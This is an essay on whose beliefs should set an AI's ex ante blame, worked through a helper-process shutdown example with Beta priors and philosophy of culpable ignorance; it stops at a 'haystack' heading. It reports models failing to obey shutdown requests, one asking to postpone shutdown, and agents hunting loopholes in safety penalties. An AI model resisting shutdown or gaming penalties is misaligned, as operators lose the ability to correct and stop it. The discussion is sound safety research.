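# Whose Beliefs Should Count When an AI's Blame Is Assessed Before It Acts

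## What is being computed when an AI is blamed before it acts?

People usually assign blame after something has gone wrong. Ex ante blame for an action depends on what the agent could have believed when choosing it, regardless of the outcome. Someone who fires a gun into a dark room deserves ex ante blame even if the room turns out to be empty.

Ex ante blame is assessed before the outcome is known, so an AI can compute it while it is still deciding. An AI system that works on its own, running commands and starting other programs, could use probabilities to estimate how much blame it would bear for a bad result under each option, and rule out the options where the estimate is too high. Whether the AI goes ahead can depend on which probabilities it uses: its own, the ones a reasonable agent would reach from the same evidence, or the ones that follow from a starting point the designer wrote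 down beforehand.

### Why a designer would want this

Shutdown is the clearest case. Suppose an operator orders an AI to stop, and it stops, but a helper process it started an hour earlier keeps running. The order has partly failed because of something the AI did. A designer would want the AI to avoid being responsible for that failure.

This is an old concern in AI safety. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. One of the paper's conditions is that the AI should build other agents only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands. An example in the paper shows how easily a design can fail this condition. An agent starting a construction project will write the software that runs the heavy machinery, and it could make the machinery halt safely when someone presses the shutdown button.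 But the agent uses utility indifference, which adds to its score after a press so that it gains nothing by preventing or causing the press. The addition also compensates for whatever the agent would have lost by leaving the machinery running. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent would not give up any of its score, however little, to make the machinery obey.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes rewriting an AI's goal so that the AI accepts shutdown. An extension covers every agent the AI creates and the agents those create in turn. It penalizes the AI for creating an agent that will not accept correction, by more than the AI could gain from doing so. This requires a known set of actions that create such agents. Hudson leaves the general definition of that set open and suggests, for the short term, counting any action that trains a neural network on a goal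 that resists correction. An everyday helper process, which will probably stop when told but might not, fits that description badly. A rule about blame can account for this uncertainty because blame comes in degrees.

Degrees of blame also let the designer set a limit above zero. This is useful because, as Soares and colleagues warn in a footnote, an agent that protects its own shutdown "at all costs" would waste valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. They are also sceptical of penalties in general, including a penalty for building agents without shutdown buttons. An agent that already stands to gain from the bad behaviour has a reason to search for versions of it that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. The same worry applies to a blame limit. If the blame figure depends on probabilities, they are one place where the agent could find a loophole.

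Current models do not always stop when ordered to, even when the order concerns only themselves. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded coding sessions, 63,000 times across seven models, and gave each model a way to check that the request came from the real operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The highest overall rate for a single model on one set of tasks was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on command-line tasks. In separate runs on those tasks with no way to check the request, the same model failed to comply 47.5% of the time. In one case another model, Kimi K3, verified the request and then asked to postpone the shutdown because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". These tests measure only whether the agent itself stops, so the figures later in this section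 for helpers left running are hypothetical.

Researchers in multi-agent planning have already developed formal models of agents that anticipate their own responsibility. In *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023) model agents that choose plans to minimise the responsibility they anticipate for a bad outcome. They show that such agents can often guarantee that the outcome does not occur, in some cases even when they cannot communicate and none of them could prevent it alone. In their example, a self-driving car at a junction does not know whether a second car has already crossed. It keeps a list of states that might be the true one but does not weigh them by likelihood. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) uses a similar test, under which an agent anticipates responsibility if there is some possible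 outcome for which it would be responsible.

A test of that kind cannot distinguish a one-in-fifty chance from a one-in-six chance. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, do use probabilities. In their example, two cars approach a snowy junction, and one would fail to stop with probability 0.2, the other with probability 0.6. If neither brakes and they crash, the car with the better chance of stopping has a degree of responsibility of 0.64, and the other has 0.24. Mu and Najib then let agents weigh this kind of responsibility against the reward they expect. The 0.2 and 0.6 are given in the model, but an AI at work has no such numbers and has to get them from somebody's beliefs.

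### Credence, evidence and epistemic state

A credence is the degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that an agent gives to a claim. An AI with credence 0.02 that a helper will keep running after a shutdown order expects this to happen about once in fifty launches. Credences should change when evidence arrives. The prior is the probability an agent holds before taking a piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. Both terms are relative to that piece of evidence, so the posterior from Monday's test results is the prior for Tuesday's. The evidence set is the information that whoever judges the agent treats it as having.

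An epistemic state is the collection of situations that someone treats as possible, with a probability for each. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, point out that each situation has to settle uncertainty about both the facts and how the world works. An AI that is about to start a helper may not know whether the host machine is set to ignore stop signals, which is a fact about that machine. It may also not know whether a helper that loses contact with its parent shuts down by itself, which depends on how such programs work.

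### Blame as expected responsibility

Chockler and Halpern first define responsibility for someone who knows everything relevant. An action's degree of responsibility is 0 if it was not a cause of the outcome, and 1/(k + 1) if it was, where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that action alone. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has responsibility 1/6 for the win. In a 6–5 election, every winning vote is already decisive, so each of those voters has responsibility 1.

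Because nobody who faces a decision knows everything relevant, Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility. They multiply the agent's degree of responsibility in each situation it considers possible by that situation's probability, then add up the results.

degree of blame = sum over situations of (responsibility in the situation × probability of the situation)

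*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) illustrates the sum with a forest fire. Someone gives equal probability to three stories about how the fire started. In the first, lightning caused it and nobody dropped a match. In the second, there was lightning and a dropped match, and either would have been enough. In the third, the fire needed both. The match has responsibility 0, 1/2 and 1 in these stories, so its degree of blame is the average, 1/2.

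A firing squad best illustrates the difference between blame and responsibility. Ten excellent marksmen shoot at a prisoner, who dies. One rifle held live bullets, the others held blanks, and no marksman knew which rifle was which. The marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 for the death, and the other nine have responsibility 0. But each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10 if he thought every rifle was equally likely to hold the live bullets.

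If a marksman assigns probability p to his own rifle being live, his degree of blame is p. A marksman who is wrongly certain that he has the live rifle therefore gets blame 1 and responsibility 0. If he is wrongly certain that he has a blank, he gets blame 0, even though his shot killed the prisoner. The formula doesn't correct mistaken beliefs, so whoever applies it has to decide whether to use them.

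### The blame difference

Chockler and Halpern leave the agent's alternatives out of their definitions on purpose, and they say that a moral judgement would have to bring them back in. An AI that is choosing between options needs the comparison too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, supply it. For an action a, an alternative a′ and a bad outcome:

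blame difference = max(0, Pr(outcome if a) − Pr(outcome if a′))

Each "Pr" is the total probability that the epistemic state assigns to the situations in which that action would lead to the outcome. The "max" keeps the result from going below zero, so an action that makes the outcome less likely earns no credit. If there are several alternatives, the agent's blameworthiness is the largest result among them.

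The measure applies to one outcome at a time. In an example from the same paper, six people will die unless an agent pulls a lever. If the agent pulls it, five still die and the sixth dies with probability 0.2. An agent who doesn't pull the lever has a blame difference of 0 for each of the five deaths, because pulling it would not have prevented them. For the sixth death, the difference is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

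Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also multiply the difference by a factor that shrinks as the alternative becomes more burdensome to the agent, so a man who declines to die in another's place gets little blame. From here on, we assume that all the options are equally burdensome, which makes the factor 1 and leaves only the blame difference.

The two measures agree in the firing squad example. If a marksman fires along with the other nine, the prisoner certainly dies. If he alone holds his fire, the prisoner dies with probability 0.9, because one of the others probably has the live rifle. The blame difference is therefore 0.1, the same as his degree of blame. The measures differ when an outcome has more causes than are necessary to produce it. A voter who knows that the count will be 11–0 has a degree of blame of 1/6 for the result but a blame difference of 0, since changing one vote would not change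 the result. This complication does not arise for an AI that starts a single helper, and the blame difference is easier to compute.

### Whose probabilities?

Neither formula specifies whose epistemic state to use. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner present this as an advantage, because the user can "plug in whatever probability distribution we consider most appropriate". They want this freedom for cases like the drunk driver who sincerely thinks the road is safe, or the doctor who never read the warnings about a drug. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, extend the measure to groups, where the choice is harder because it is unclear what a group's beliefs are. They suggest using one member's beliefs or society's view of what a reasonable agent would believe. Their definition works with either, but they insist that anyone applying it be explicit about the choice.

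Halpern's 2014 paper lists three epistemic states that could be used to assess a single agent's blame: the one the agent actually had before acting, the one it should have had before acting, and the one it has after acting. Citing the legal scholars Hart and Honoré, Halpern notes that different legal theories have treated each state as relevant to responsibility.

Using an agent's beliefs after acting can give a very different degree of blame than using the other belief states. If a marksman later finds out which rifle was live, his degree of blame on his new beliefs becomes 0 or 1, the same as his degree of responsibility. That may be the right way to look back on an event, but it doesn't help an agent that has yet to choose. Halpern says that someone wondering whether to throw a rock at a bottle should use the probabilities from before the throw. Forecasting its later beliefs doesn't help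 the agent either, because if it updates consistently, its expected later credence equals its current one. Blame based on beliefs held after acting is excluded here because it is not ex ante blame.

Two of Halpern's candidates remain, and the formulas are open enough to allow a third that is not on the list. The own-credence standard computes ex ante blame from the AI's actual credences. The reasonable-agent standard computes it from what a reasonable agent with the AI's evidence would believe. The designer-fixed standard computes it from a prior and an update rule that the designer sets. This gives the calculation a known starting point, whether or not the AI holds or ought to hold the beliefs used.

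Proposals for corrigible AI already choose whose beliefs count, sometimes with little discussion. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) restates the condition about created agents as "corrigible progeny" and penalises an assistant for any expected change in whether its off switch works. The expected change is calculated from the assistant's own posterior. This penalty is for impact, with no mention of blame, but like the own-credence standard it depends on the assistant's beliefs, so an assistant that wrongly believes its action won't affect the switch incurs no penalty for that effect.

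### The helper example

The standards can give very different results. For example, an AI with a long job might need a helper process to do part of it. It can start the helper with or without a relay, a small piece of code that passes on shutdown orders. Skipping the relay saves so little time that the calculation can ignore it. The bad outcome is that an operator orders a shutdown and the helper keeps running. In this example, a shutdown order is certain to come, so its probability doesn't affect the calculation.

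The AI has a log of 40 earlier launches without a relay, each followed by a shutdown order. The helper survived the order in 3 of them. With a relay, the probability of survival is 0.01 on every standard, so the standards differ only on launches without one.

The AI's own credence that a helper without a relay will survive is 0.02. The example leaves open how the AI arrived at that number, which is well below the raw frequency in the log (3/40, or 0.075). If the true rate were 0.02, slightly less than one in twenty logs of 40 launches would show three or more survivors. The credence therefore fits the log poorly but doesn't contradict it, and the own-credence standard uses 0.02 regardless.

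The other standards need a rule for turning the log into a probability. The usual tool for a yes-or-no event with an unknown rate is the Beta distribution, which spreads belief over all the rates from 0 to 1. Its two parameters can be read as counts from imaginary earlier launches. Beta(20, 80) represents the beliefs of someone who behaves as if they had seen 20 helpers survive and 80 stop. Updating on real launches means adding the real counts to the imaginary ones. The probability that the next helper survives is the combined number of survivors divided by the combined number of launches.

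The counts can be added to the prior's parameters because multiplying powers adds their exponents. For a survival rate r, the prior density, Beta(a, b), is proportional to r^(a−1) × (1 − r)^(b−1). The probability of the logged results, 3 survivors and 37 that stopped, is proportional to r^3 × (1 − r)^37. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the product of the two, so it is Beta(a + 3, b + 37), with mean (a + 3)/(a + b + 40).

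For the reasonable-agent standard, we start with the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats every survival rate as equally likely before we see the log. Whether a reasonable agent would start there is debatable. The posterior probability of survival is (1 + 3)/(2 + 40) = 4/42, or about 0.095. This result depends mostly on the log, because the prior is equivalent to only two imaginary launches and the log contains 40 real ones.

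In the designer-fixed case, the designer has chosen Beta(20, 80), which puts the survival rate at 0.20 before any evidence. The log's 3 survivals in 40 launches lower the estimate to (20 + 3)/(100 + 40) = 23/140, or about 0.164. The estimate is closer to 0.20 than to the log's rate of 0.075 because the designer's prior counts as 100 imaginary launches, two and a half times the 40 real ones.

Subtracting the 0.01 for a launch with the relay gives the blame differences. Suppose the designer has set a limit of 0.05.

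| Standard | Survival probability without relay | Survival probability with relay | Blame difference | Launch without relay, limit 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own-credence | 0.020 | 0.01 | 0.010 | permitted |
| Reasonable-agent, uniform prior | 0.095 | 0.01 | 0.085 | ruled out |
| Designer-fixed, Beta(20, 80) | 0.164 | 0.01 | 0.154 | ruled out |

Every row has the same action, log and formula, and only the beliefs differ. The AI may skip the relay only if its blame is computed from its own beliefs.

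The comparison assumes that the job needs a helper, so the AI's only alternative to launching without a relay is launching with one. If the AI could also do the job without a helper, the survival probability for that option would be 0. The blame differences for launching without a relay would rise to 0.020, 0.095 and 0.164, but the verdicts would not change. Launching with the relay would then have its own blame difference of 0.01, which is within the limit on every standard.

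The choice of standard changes the verdict only for limits from 0.010 up to 0.154. At a limit of 0.005 every standard forbids the launch without a relay, and at 0.2 every standard allows it. The range of disagreement is wide in practice. Over a thousand launches, the expected number of additional helpers that survive without relays is about 10 under the AI's credence, about 85 under the uniform prior, and about 154 under the designer's prior.

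## Should blame follow what an agent believes or what its evidence supports?

Moral philosophers face the same choice when they ask what a person who doesn't know all the facts ought to do. Derek Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), distinguished three senses of "ought". In the fact-relative sense, what you ought to do depends on how things are, whether or not you could know it. In the evidence-relative sense, it depends on what your evidence supports, and in the belief-relative sense, it depends on what you believe.

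Kiesewetter's *A Dilemma for Parfit's Conception of Normativity* (2012) discusses Parfit's example of a poisonous snake. You believe that you will survive only if you run away, but in fact you will survive only if you stand still. In the belief-relative sense you ought to run, and in the fact-relative sense you ought to stand still. What you ought to do in the evidence-relative sense depends on how you came by your belief. If a guide you had good reason to trust told you to run, you ought to run. If you read a reliable warning sign that morning but misremember it, you ought to stand still.

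In the helper example, the fact-relative answer depends on whether this particular helper would survive a shutdown order, the evidence-relative answer depends on the log, and the belief-relative answer depends on the AI's credence of 0.02.

### Why unknown facts cannot guide a choice

The standard example comes from the philosopher Frank Jackson. *The “Prospective View” of Obligation* (Smith 2011) sets out a version by Michael Zimmerman. Jill is a physician whose patient, John, has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug B would certainly cure him partially. On Jill's evidence, drugs A and C each have an even chance of curing him completely or killing him. In fact, A would cure him completely and C would kill him.

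| Option | Possible outcomes | Value of each | Expected value | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | Complete cure or death, 0.5 each | 50 or −100 | −25 | 50 |
| Drug B | Partial cure | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Drug C | Complete cure or death, 0.5 each | 50 or −100 | −25 | −100 |
| No drug | Permanent illness | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Given the facts, Jill ought to give drug A, but she has no way of telling that it is the safe one. For all she knows, it has an even chance of killing a man with a skin complaint, so she should obviously give drug B. If the rule were to do whatever is in fact best, she couldn't use it to decide, and her sensible choice would be a mistake.

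Parfit used a similar case, in which 100 miners are trapped in one of two shafts and the rescuers don't know which. Flooding both shafts is certain to save 90. Flooding just one is equally likely to save or kill all 100. Parfit concluded that people deciding what to do can ignore the fact-relative "ought".

This case also shows why a belief-relative standard needs probabilities. Parfit defined the belief-relative "ought" as what a person would have reason to do if their beliefs were true. Kiesewetter points out that the rescuers' beliefs are already true, though incomplete. The definition therefore wrongly implies that they ought to flood one shaft, since that would be best on the facts. The blame difference avoids this problem because it weights each possible situation by its probability.

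Jill's case rules out the facts as a guide, but we can't use it to choose between beliefs and evidence, because Jill believes exactly what her evidence supports. To separate them, suppose that she misreads a trial report and becomes 99% sure that drug C is the cure. By her own credences, C now has an expected value of 0.99 × 50 − 0.01 × 100 = 48.5, compared with 40 for drug B. (Any credence above 14/15, or about 0.93, would be enough to favor C.) She now ought to give John a different drug in each sense of "ought": A on the facts, B on the evidence and C on her beliefs. If she gives him C, he dies, and the original case doesn't settle whether she deserves blame for that.

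### Smith's criticism of Zimmerman's argument

Zimmerman thinks the case does more than show that obligation doesn't depend on the facts. On his Prospective View, a person ought to choose the option with the greatest expected value, using the probabilities her evidence warrants. His argument assumes that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong. A conscientious Jill would give drug B. But if obligation depended on the facts, she would know that giving B was wrong, because one of the other two drugs, A or C, is certain to be better. Zimmerman concludes that obligation doesn't depend on the facts.

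One of Smith's two objections is that the argument draws an arbitrary line at certainty. Suppose Jill also has evidence about moral philosophy that makes her 99.98% confident that obligation depends on the facts. She would still be wise to give drug B, although she thinks it almost certainly wrong. Zimmerman allows that a conscientious person can risk doing wrong in this way. Her confidence could rise to 99.998% and beyond without changing the sensible choice, so it is hard to see why complete certainty should change it.

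Smith considers the other objection more serious. Harry, another physician, has a patient called Renee with a moderately serious tremor. He can do nothing or choose one of two treatments, and he has no idea how likely any of the outcomes are. The worst outcome of doing nothing has a value of −30. The treatments could leave Renee unable to use a hand, and their worst outcomes have values of −110 and −160. A reliable senior colleague tells Harry that doing nothing does not have the greatest expected value, but doesn't tell him which treatment does.

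Smith thinks a conscientious Harry would do nothing, since he would not risk Renee's hand without knowing the odds. He would know that doing nothing is wrong on the Prospective View. By Zimmerman's own reasoning, a rule that needs less information would then have to replace the Prospective View, such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The same argument could defeat that rule in a case with even less information. Smith concludes that the argument can't establish any account of obligation.

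An evidence-relative standard can also be unusable for an AI. An AI with a million-line log and one second to decide may be unable to work out what the log supports. If we want a standard that an agent can always apply, we have reason to judge the agent by what it believes at that moment.

### The case for using the agent's beliefs

The moral philosopher W. D. Ross changed his mind on this question in the 1930s and came to favor belief over evidence. A wiser or better-informed person might foresee consequences that the agent does not, but Ross argued that this does nothing to make it reasonable for the agent to act on them, because the agent neither knows nor thinks that they will happen (quoted in Zimmerman, 2007, *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*).

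Zimmerman replies with another version of Jackson's case. A doctor driving to a patient can choose from three routes. One takes 30 minutes. Of the other two, one takes 25 minutes and the other two hours, but she doesn't know which is which. She ought to take the 30-minute route because the available evidence favours it, whether or not she thinks so. Ross is right that other people's information doesn't count, but it doesn't follow that the doctor's mistakes about her own information count.

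Some of Zimmerman's objections to Ross also apply to the own-credence standard. If obligation follows belief, people who have formed no belief about what suits their situation have no obligations in it. Similarly, under the own-credence standard, an AI that never considers whether a helper might survive gets no blame if the helper does survive. Zimmerman also objects that careful inquiry into one's obligations would become pointless. An AI whose credence already permits the launch has no blame-related reason to count the log again.

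Another of the objections does not apply to the own-credence standard. The objection is that, on Ross's view, even a vile act becomes right if the agent believes it is the most suitable one. Under the own-credence standard, the designer chooses the bad outcome and the limit, and the AI supplies only the probabilities. Kiesewetter (2018), in *What kind of perspectivism?*, similarly argues that the view that we ought to do whatever we believe best comes close to denying that moral judgments can be mistaken. Kiesewetter finds it harder to rule out a view on which our obligations depend on the reasons we would have if our beliefs were true.

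The best argument for using beliefs concerns blame, which doesn't have to follow the same rule as obligation. Kiesewetter discusses a case by Judith Jarvis Thomson in which Billy comes home, flips a light switch as he does every evening, and by a freak series of coincidences causes an electrical discharge that badly burns his neighbour. Thomson thinks Billy ought not to have flipped the switch, while T. M. Scanlon thinks flipping it was permissible, but it is fairly uncontroversial that Billy is not to blame.

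Ignorance excuses in more ordinary cases too. Alvarez and Littlejohn, in *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, say that you should be excused for putting sugar in the tea if you didn't know that someone had added arsenic to it. They find little disagreement among philosophers that such ignorance excuses, provided the person is not to blame for it.

Beliefs can also make an agent more blameworthy than the evidence would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) quotes a case by the philosopher Gideon Rosen. Dorfman buys arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar to would-be poisoners, and puts it in his wife's tea. The powder is arsenic, and she dies. The evidence suggested it was probably sugar, so an evidence-relative standard would give Dorfman relatively little blame. Yet he seems just as guilty as a poisoner who bought from a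 reliable supplier.

The same thing could happen with a helper. Suppose the log showed 40 launches and no survivors. Starting from the uniform prior, the probability of survival without a relay would be 1/42, or about 0.024, and the blame difference would be 0.014, within the limit of 0.05. If the AI nevertheless believed that the helper had an even chance of surviving, it could launch without a relay under the reasonable-agent standard but not under the own-credence standard, which would give a blame difference of 0.49.

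### Belief and knowledge in formal definitions

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, defines responsibility using the agent's own beliefs. An agent is responsible for an outcome if its action caused the outcome and it believed, before acting, that another action would have made the outcome less likely. An agent that caused the outcome is also responsible if it believed another action would have left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it.

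The provision for equally likely outcomes handles firing squads in which every rifle is live. Each marksman may be sure that the prisoner will die whatever he does, so his blame difference is 0. Beckers finds it unacceptable that nobody would then be responsible. The probability of the outcome still takes priority, because an agent might otherwise escape responsibility by making a disaster certain. In one of Beckers's examples, an assassin raises the probability of an explosion from 0.6 to 1 while lowering the probability that he causes it from 0.6 to 0.4.

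In the helper example, the AI believes that skipping the relay raises the probability of survival from 0.01 to 0.02, so it would be responsible if the helper survived as a result. An AI that was certain helpers always stop, with or without a relay, would not be responsible, whatever its log contained. This fits poorly with Beckers's introduction, which roughly requires that the agent "should have been able to foresee" the outcome. The difference is hard to see in the examples because Beckers often describes the characters' expectations as reasonable.

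Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, hold that an agent is to blame for an outcome only if it knew how to prevent it. In their example, a self-driving truck whose brakes have failed is approaching a junction. The driver of a car knows that one of two actions, slowing down or speeding up, would prevent a collision, but she can't tell which because she doesn't know the truck's exact speed. If she chooses wrongly, she is not to blame. A self-driving car that receives the truck's speed by radio does know which to choose, so it would be to blame for a collision.

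In the formal version, an agent is to blame for an outcome if it occurs and the agent had an action that would have prevented it in every starting situation the agent could not tell apart from the real one. This is too demanding for the helper example. If the job needs a helper, the AI could never be to blame for the helper's survival, because even a relay leaves a probability of 0.01 that the helper survives. The definition also excludes mistaken beliefs. The real situation is always one the agent can't rule out, so the agent may lack information but can't have misread it.

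### How people judge an ignorant machine

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested whether ordinary people excuse an AI's ignorance. The 513 American participants each read one of twelve versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot that makes its own decisions. Jarvis either knew about the pollution or did not. Either a dry season led to serious illness, or heavy rain diluted the fertilizer and nobody became ill. Participants rated how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved, on scales from 1 to 7.

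In Stuart and Kneer's study, only knowledge had a large effect on blame. They measured effects by partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains after setting aside the other factors. It was 0.219 for knowledge, 0.038 for the type of agent and 0.002 for the outcome. Knowledge also had the largest effect on wrongness ratings, at 0.189. When Jarvis did not know about the pollution, the average wrongness rating was below the midpoint whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot.

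A human or company that didn't know about the pollution got more blame when people fell ill than when nobody did, whereas the robot got less. The drop was statistically significant for a robot that knew about the pollution (p = 0.047), but not quite for one that didn't (p = 0.078). Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that when something goes badly wrong, people look for a human who is really responsible. They warn that an AI trained on such reactions could learn to prefer riskier actions. These ratings would also be a poor guide to blame assessed before an agent acts, because they vary with the outcome.

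The results support treating ignorance as an excuse, for machines as well as people. But the story says only that Jarvis "does not know this". It doesn't say whether he had ignored a warning label or nobody could have known, so the experiment can't show whether people excuse carelessness.

### The drunk driver and the doctor

In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's cases of the drunk driver and the doctor, using the agent's own probabilities clearly gives the wrong answer about blame. The driver has had several bottles of beer, thinks an accident is unlikely, and runs over a pedestrian. The doctor believes a drug has no harmful side effects, and a patient with a heart condition takes it and dies. The doctor had been too lazy to read the literature sent to him, which warned specifically about such patients. If he gave no probability at all to the drug harming his patient, his blame difference would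 be 0.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge the doctor by the probabilities he would have had if he had read the warnings. He had the warnings but hadn't read them, so anyone who blames him is counting them as his evidence because he should have read them. Blaming the driver doesn't require adding to his evidence, because he knew how much he had drunk and drew the wrong conclusion about the risk.

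Philosophers call such ignorance culpable, meaning that the agent is to blame for it and so can't use it as an excuse. If the own-credence standard failed only when ignorance was culpable, a designer could keep the standard and add an exception. The exception would need a test for culpability, and the available tests give conflicting results in a case that an AI could easily produce.

Suppose the AI's credence of 0.02 comes from a misreading. It opened the whole log and had no reason to doubt its count, but it recorded that all 40 helpers had stopped, when 3 had not. Its credence is reasonable given what it thinks the log shows, since 40 launches in which every helper stopped would support a credence of about 0.024. The AI made no earlier choice like the driver's choice to drink or the doctor's choice not to read.

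### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

The most common account of culpable ignorance traces it to something the agent did earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with John, who works at a fitness centre and presses a button he thinks is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. John may have thrown away the operating booklet unread or ignored a sign above the button. Holly Smith calls such an act "benighting", because it leaves the agent in the dark. John is to blame for Mary's injury if the benighting act was under his control, caused his ignorance, was wrong and was itself blameworthy.

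Tracing blame back to an earlier act gives the right verdict on the drunk driver and the doctor. But it excuses the AI that misread its log, because no earlier act or omission by the AI led to the miscount. The launch without a relay would still be within the limit.

Tracing is also hard to use in advance. If an AI had skipped half the log to save time, that would be a benighting act to trace back to, but the AI could only take it into account if it recognised the act when deciding about the relay. If it recognised that its credence rested on a careless reading, it could read the log again. If it didn't, a calculation from its own beliefs could not include the extra blame.

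### Volitionism and its regress

Zimmerman, Rosen and Neil Levy have argued that tracing leads much further back than it seems to. Their position, volitionism, starts from the principle that people who act in ignorance are to blame only if they are to blame for the ignorance. Nobody can simply decide what to believe, so blame for ignorance has to come from an earlier act, such as discarding the booklet. But the same principle applies to that act. If John threw the booklet away without realising that he ought to keep it, he is to blame only if he is to blame for that ignorance, and that blame has to come from a still earlier act.

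The regress can stop only at an act of clear-eyed akrasia, which someone performs while consciously believing it to be wrong, all things considered. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, Zimmerman and Levy think that ignorance rarely results from such acts, so most ordinary blame for ignorant wrongdoing is mistaken. Rosen is more sceptical still, concluding that we can hardly ever be confident that anyone is blameworthy, because clear-eyed akrasia looks much like ordinary weakness of will, in which people talk themselves out of their better judgment before acting.

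Volitionism excuses the AI that misread its log, and it would excuse almost any other AI with a blame limit. An AI that reliably rules out every action it believes would exceed the limit never knowingly exceeds it. If exceeding the limit is the relevant kind of wrong, such an AI could never be to blame, however badly it read its evidence.

Zimmerman's position also shows that favoring evidence in one debate does not commit someone to favoring it in the other. He thinks that evidence determines what people ought to do, but that people are to blame only if they believed, at some point in the history of the act, that they were doing wrong. On his account, the Jill who misread the trial report acts wrongly by giving drug C but may still be blameless.

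Most philosophers reject the sceptical conclusion and look for a faulty step in the argument for it. Alvarez and Littlejohn attack the principle that blame for acting in ignorance requires blame for the ignorance. That principle can't rest on a general rule that people are culpable for acting in some state only if they are culpable for being in it, because people are culpable for many things they do while on Earth without being culpable for being here. However, they use this point to defend blaming people who know all the relevant facts but fail to see that they are acting wrongly. They accept that blameless ignorance of fact excuses, so their argument doesn't help anyone who wants to blame the AI for its miscount.

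Other critics argue that blame requires less awareness. Alexander Guerrero argues that knowingly taking a moral risk can be enough. On his view, someone who doesn't know whether a creature has significant moral status shouldn't kill it without a weighty reason. Philip Robichaud argues that a driver whose brake lights fail can be to blame for the accident if he thought only that checking them would be good. Levy replies that when people have sufficient but not decisive reasons to do something, chance plays too large a part in whether they do it. Guerrero's proposal is close to what the own-credence standard already measures. The AI is aware of a small additional risk and could bear a small amount of blame for taking it, but it is still excused for the risk it failed to notice.

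William FitzPatrick allows blame for ignorance that comes from vices such as laziness, arrogance or overconfidence, even if the person doesn't see them as vices. His example is Mr. Potter, a ruthless businessman who thinks that his methods are "permissibly aggressive". Levy objects that someone like Potter, given what he believes, has no reason to change. On FitzPatrick's view, whether an AI could be blamed would depend on whether the miscount was part of a pattern. A model that habitually skims its logs and assumes the best might have something like a vice, but a single slip by a careful model would not count as one.

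### Capacity views

George Sher, Randolph Clarke and Fernando Rudy-Hiller don't require awareness for blame. On their capacity views, someone can be directly to blame for an unwitting act if they had the capacity and a fair opportunity to notice what they missed, and should have noticed it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a pilot who starts to take off without noticing that the gust lock, which holds the controls in place on the ground, is still engaged. Tracing the pilot's blame back to a skipped checklist might also handle this case.

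A forgotten stove is a harder case for tracing. A house burns down because Frank left the stove on. He had never forgotten it before, and it had never occurred to him to be more careful. There seems to be no earlier choice to blame him for, yet many people think he is to blame. Capacity theorists can explain this, because he was able to notice that the stove was on, had the chance to, and should have. Their critics reply that many supposed cases of this kind do involve an earlier choice. That reply does not apply to the misreading AI, since we have stipulated that there was no earlier choice.

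Rudy-Hiller requires that the ignorance itself be culpable, whereas Clarke requires only that it be faulty. Sher insists that people do not choose to exercise the relevant capacities. His view would make an AI easier to judge, because nobody would have to decide whether it chose to count carelessly.

An AI's developers could test whether it has the capacity. Suppose they give the same model the same log a hundred times, and it counts the survivors correctly in 98 runs. Then it evidently has the capacity. It also had the opportunity, because the whole log was available and there was time to count again. It should have noticed the survivors, because the count was the main evidence about a risk it was about to take. A capacity theorist could therefore blame it for the launch.

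If the model miscounts every time, perhaps because it mistakes an unfamiliar status code for a normal stop, it lacks the capacity to count correctly and would have an excuse. The reasonable-agent standard would still rule out the launch, unless the imagined reasonable agent also lacked that capacity.

Whether that is too harsh depends on what the blame is for. People care about excuses because it is unfair to resent or punish someone who could not have done better. But an AI that applies a blame limit before acting isn't punishing anyone. In the helper example, refusing the excuse only requires the AI to add a relay, while accepting it means that a helper may keep running after a shutdown order.

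However, a capacity view shares a difficulty with tracing. The misreading AI can't apply the view to itself at the moment of launch, because it would have to notice the mistake it has missed. The probability it should have used has to come from something other than its current credence, such as a second count of the log by a separate program.

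## How does negligence law decide what someone should have known?

Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. Defendants often say, truthfully, that they saw no danger. Judges have therefore had to decide whether an honest belief is enough to excuse them, and the leading case involved a haystack.

### The haystack

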